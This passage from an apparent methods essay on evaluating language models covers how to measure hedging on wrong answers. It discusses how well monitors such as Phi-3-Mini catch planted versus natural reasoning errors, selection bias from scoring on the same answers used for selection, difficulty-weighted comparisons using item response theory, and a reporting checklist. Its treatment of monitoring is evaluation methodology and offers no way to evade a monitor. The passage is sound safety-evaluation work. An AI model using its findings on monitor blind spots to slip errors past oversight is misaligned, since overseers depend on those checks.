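F1 is 1 for a perfect monitor and low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.18.

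The table shows how well the monitor Phi-3-Mini judged reasoning by GPT-OSS 120B on MATH and on LSAT logic puzzles.

| Test | Errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Planted | 0.904 | 0.772 | 0.832 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.718 | 0.349 | 0.470 |
| LSAT | Planted | 0.548 | 0.354 | 0.430 |
| LSAT | Natural | 0.954 | 0.907 | 0.930 |

On MATH, the monitor caught more than three quarters of planted errors but only about a third of natural ones, so an evaluator who used only planted errors would have overrated it. On the LSAT puzzles, the same evaluator would have badly underrated it. Planted errors are therefore not consistently easier to catch than natural ones, and a fixed correction would not make up for the difference.

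The natural errors came from harder problems, so these gaps may partly reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the origin of the errors. They may also reflect the share of answers that are wrong, because F1 depends on it. Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. Its F1 is 0.84 if half the answers are wrong, but the same monitor's F1 is 0.24 if 2 percent are wrong. F1 scores from easy and hard tests are therefore not comparable unless the share of wrong answers is the same. Roytburg and colleagues also report the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on that share. Across all the larger models, this average for Phi-3-Mini fell from 0.865 on planted errors to 0.793 on natural ones on MATH, but rose from 0.646 to 0.830 on the LSAT puzzles, so the reversal isn't an artefact of F1.

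Mahmud keeps the task fixed and compares real and planted faults in the same 42 chip designs. Language models made the real faults when writing the code, and each planted fault changes a single operator. Twelve models missed the real fault in 28 of 504 cases and the planted fault in 9 of 504. Ten of the twelve missed more real faults than planted ones. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 504 cases suggest, because each design appears twelve times.

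Planted errors can also look easy to catch because a system withholds many answers that don't contain them. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in right answers, and the system withheld 70 to 100 percent of the altered answers, depending on the kind. It had withheld 33 to 42 percent of the same answers before they were altered. It withheld 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself, not much more than its 35.7 percent rate for right answers.

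One possible remedy is to plant errors in realistic proportions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers, spread evenly over several categories. It suggests weighting the results by how often each kind of error occurs in a random sample of papers, which would require finding the natural errors first. Even planted errors that closely match natural ones may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted errors that were often identical to the models' own mistakes, but the models still didn't learn to correct themselves. That study concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests.

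In the hedging test, planted errors are best used to check that the model can express doubt and that the judge can recognise it. The hedging rate should be measured on natural errors.

### Separate answers for choosing and scoring

Choosing questions by a model's errors and then scoring the model on the same answers biases the result. Suppose a model has exactly a 90 percent chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. To find the hard ones, an evaluator asks each question four times and keeps those with at most two right answers. The evaluator will keep about 52 questions because of bad luck alone. The model's accuracy on these questions is 48 percent on the answers used to choose them and 90 percent on new answers.

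Regression to the mean would thus make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident by 42 points. The model's hedging rate on wrong answers might not change in this example, but the evaluator would attribute that rate to questions the model gets right 48 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. Selecting on hedging itself directly distorts the rate, because answers chosen for being confidently wrong have a hedging rate of zero by construction.

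The remedy is to collect two batches of answers, one for choosing questions or sorting them by difficulty and the other for measuring accuracy and hedging. Reflection did this in its monitorability tests of Beam. A second batch removes the effect of luck but not the effect of a wrong answer key, because a model that knows the right answer will be marked wrong on that question in both batches.

Mahmud did not use a second batch to score the hardest subset, which consists of the 22 pairs on which at least half of the twelve models made a mistake. Average accuracy was 67 percent on this subset, compared with 86 percent on the full test. Because the same answers were used to select the pairs and to score the models, Mahmud rightly warns that the lower figure is a biased estimate for those models and offers the subset for testing future ones.

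The same precaution applies to choosing between methods. Venkat and Anjali developed several confidence rules on BIRD, then tested them unchanged on Spider. Their preferred rule combined agreement among repeated answers with a set of automatic checks. Its AUROC was slightly higher than that of agreement alone on BIRD (0.730 against 0.721) and lower on Spider (0.725 against 0.749), but chance could explain either difference. The rule's advantage over the original confidence score did hold up, at 0.106 on BIRD and 0.159 on Spider.

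### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

A better model makes fewer errors, and its errors usually fall on harder questions, so comparing overall hedging rates can mislead. In the table, two imaginary models each answer 1,000 questions at three levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Errors by model A | Errors by model B | Share of errors hedged, A and B alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 200 | 80% |
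| Medium | 90 | 300 | 50% |
| Hard | 300 | 400 | 20% |

Overall, A hedges on 28 percent of its errors and B on 43 percent, although they hedge equally often at every difficulty level. B seems better only because more of its errors are on easy questions. A plot of hedging rate by difficulty would show identical curves for A and B.

If the evaluator needs a single number, the answer is to average the levels with the same weights for both models:

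$$\bar h=\sum_z \mu_z\,h_z$$

Here *h<sub>z</sub>* is the share of errors hedged at difficulty level *z*, and *μ<sub>z</sub>* is the weight of that level. The weights sum to 1. Equal weights give both models an average of 50 percent. Reweighting makes the average less precise when a level has few errors. A third of A's average depends on ten errors at the easy level, so its margin of error is about 9 points, roughly what 116 errors would give without reweighting. It would be better to ask more easy questions until that level also has enough errors.

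The evaluator can also compare the models at equal accuracy. A gets 70 percent of the hard questions right, and B gets 70 percent of the medium ones. On those questions, A hedges on 20 percent of its errors and B on 50 percent, which is consistent with the identical curves because the questions differ in difficulty. Someone choosing a model for a particular job should compare hedging on the same questions, where the two are equal. A researcher asking whether stronger models are better at recognising their limits should compare them at equal accuracy, where B does better.

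Comparing models on equally difficult questions requires a common scale. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, built one for each of 25 benchmarks, in most cases from the results of 12 models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. In its simplest form, a model of ability *θ* gets a question of difficulty *b* right with probability

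$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability *θ* equals a question's difficulty *b* is right half the time, and 98 percent accuracy requires an ability about 3.9 units higher. Plotting hedging against *b* compares models on equally difficult questions, while plotting it against *b* − *θ*, one way to express model-relative difficulty, compares them at equal expected accuracy.

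Sun and colleagues treat a benchmark as a distribution of question difficulties, so its score depends on the mix of questions as well as the model. They tested a form of reweighting on eight mathematics benchmarks by dropping questions until the rest were spread more evenly by difficulty. They measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of 12 models matched the ranking from the other seven combined, where 1 means an identical order. Average agreement rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Dropping questions at random gave 0.895. About 60 percent of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight didn't improve.

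These were rankings by accuracy. Applying the method to hedging is a proposal that assumes equally difficult questions offer equal chances to notice an error. A trick question and a long calculation may have the same difficulty score, but a model could be much more likely to express doubt about the calculation.

### When most use is easy

A company that uses a model for routine questions may object that it doesn't matter how the model behaves on hard ones. Behaviour on easy tasks does matter, and the evaluator should report it in a form that reflects use. If *u<sub>z</sub>* is the share of use at level *z* and *e<sub>z</sub>* is the error rate there, the share of all answers that are wrong without a hedge is

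$$\sum_z u_z\,e_z\,(1-h_z)$$

Suppose that 90 percent of the tasks in actual use are easy, 8 percent are medium and 2 percent are hard. In 10,000 answers, model A would make 102 unhedged errors and model B would make 544. This large difference in practical risk comes entirely from accuracy and doesn't appear in the difficulty curves, so the evaluator should report both the curves and the expected number of unhedged errors.

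The calculation also shows that hard questions matter even when they are rare. They make up only 2 percent of use but produce 48 of A's 102 unhedged errors, while easy questions produce 18. The 18 is uncertain because it comes from the ten easy errors in the test. The 95 percent interval for A's hedging rate on easy questions runs from 49 to 94 percent, which corresponds to about 5 to 46 unhedged errors.

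The mix of questions a model receives can change when a company finds new uses for it. Readers who have the results for each difficulty level can weight them to match their own mix.

### Harder questions in the same format

Another objection is that harder tests also differ in subject and format, as the mathematics and trivia tests used by Xie and colleagues did. The best answer is to vary difficulty within one format.

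Sun and colleagues use a method called BenchFill, in which a language model rewrites existing questions to reach a chosen difficulty. One chess problem grew from an 8×8 board with six black rooks to a 9×9 board with seven, and its difficulty rose from 0.864 to 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 24 rewritten questions from eight benchmarks, the difficulty differed from the target by 0.005 on average, and human experts accepted all 24.

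The researchers also tested whether BenchFill's new questions help detect progress. They trained three models to improve at a level of difficulty that a set of 30 competition problems hardly covered. Adding one rewritten question made the improvement statistically detectable for all three. None of the improvements was detectable with the original sets, or with sets that added one question from a simpler rewriting method. The test favoured BenchFill, because the researchers knew which difficulty level the models had improved at and added a question at that level. A study of hedging would need far more than one extra question, even if models attempted it many times.

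Keeping the format fixed limits how widely the result applies, so the evaluator should repeat the test in a second format. If hedging changes with difficulty the same way in both formats, difficulty is the more likely cause.

### A reporting checklist

This checklist is also a proposal, although some of its items, such as confidence intervals, are standard advice. For each secondary property, the evaluator should report:

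- the number of informative cases, the number of questions and the number of independent sources behind them
- the number of cases planned, the rule for stopping and any shortfall
- a 95 percent interval that allows for clustering
- accuracy on the same questions, and how often the model shows the same behaviour when it is right
- how the evaluator chose the questions, and whether separate answers produced the scores
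- who checked the answer key and the judge, and how many results changed
- separate results for planted and natural errors
- results at each level of difficulty, along with an average weighted by use and the weights behind it
- "too few cases to measure" in place of a score wherever the planned minimum was out of reach
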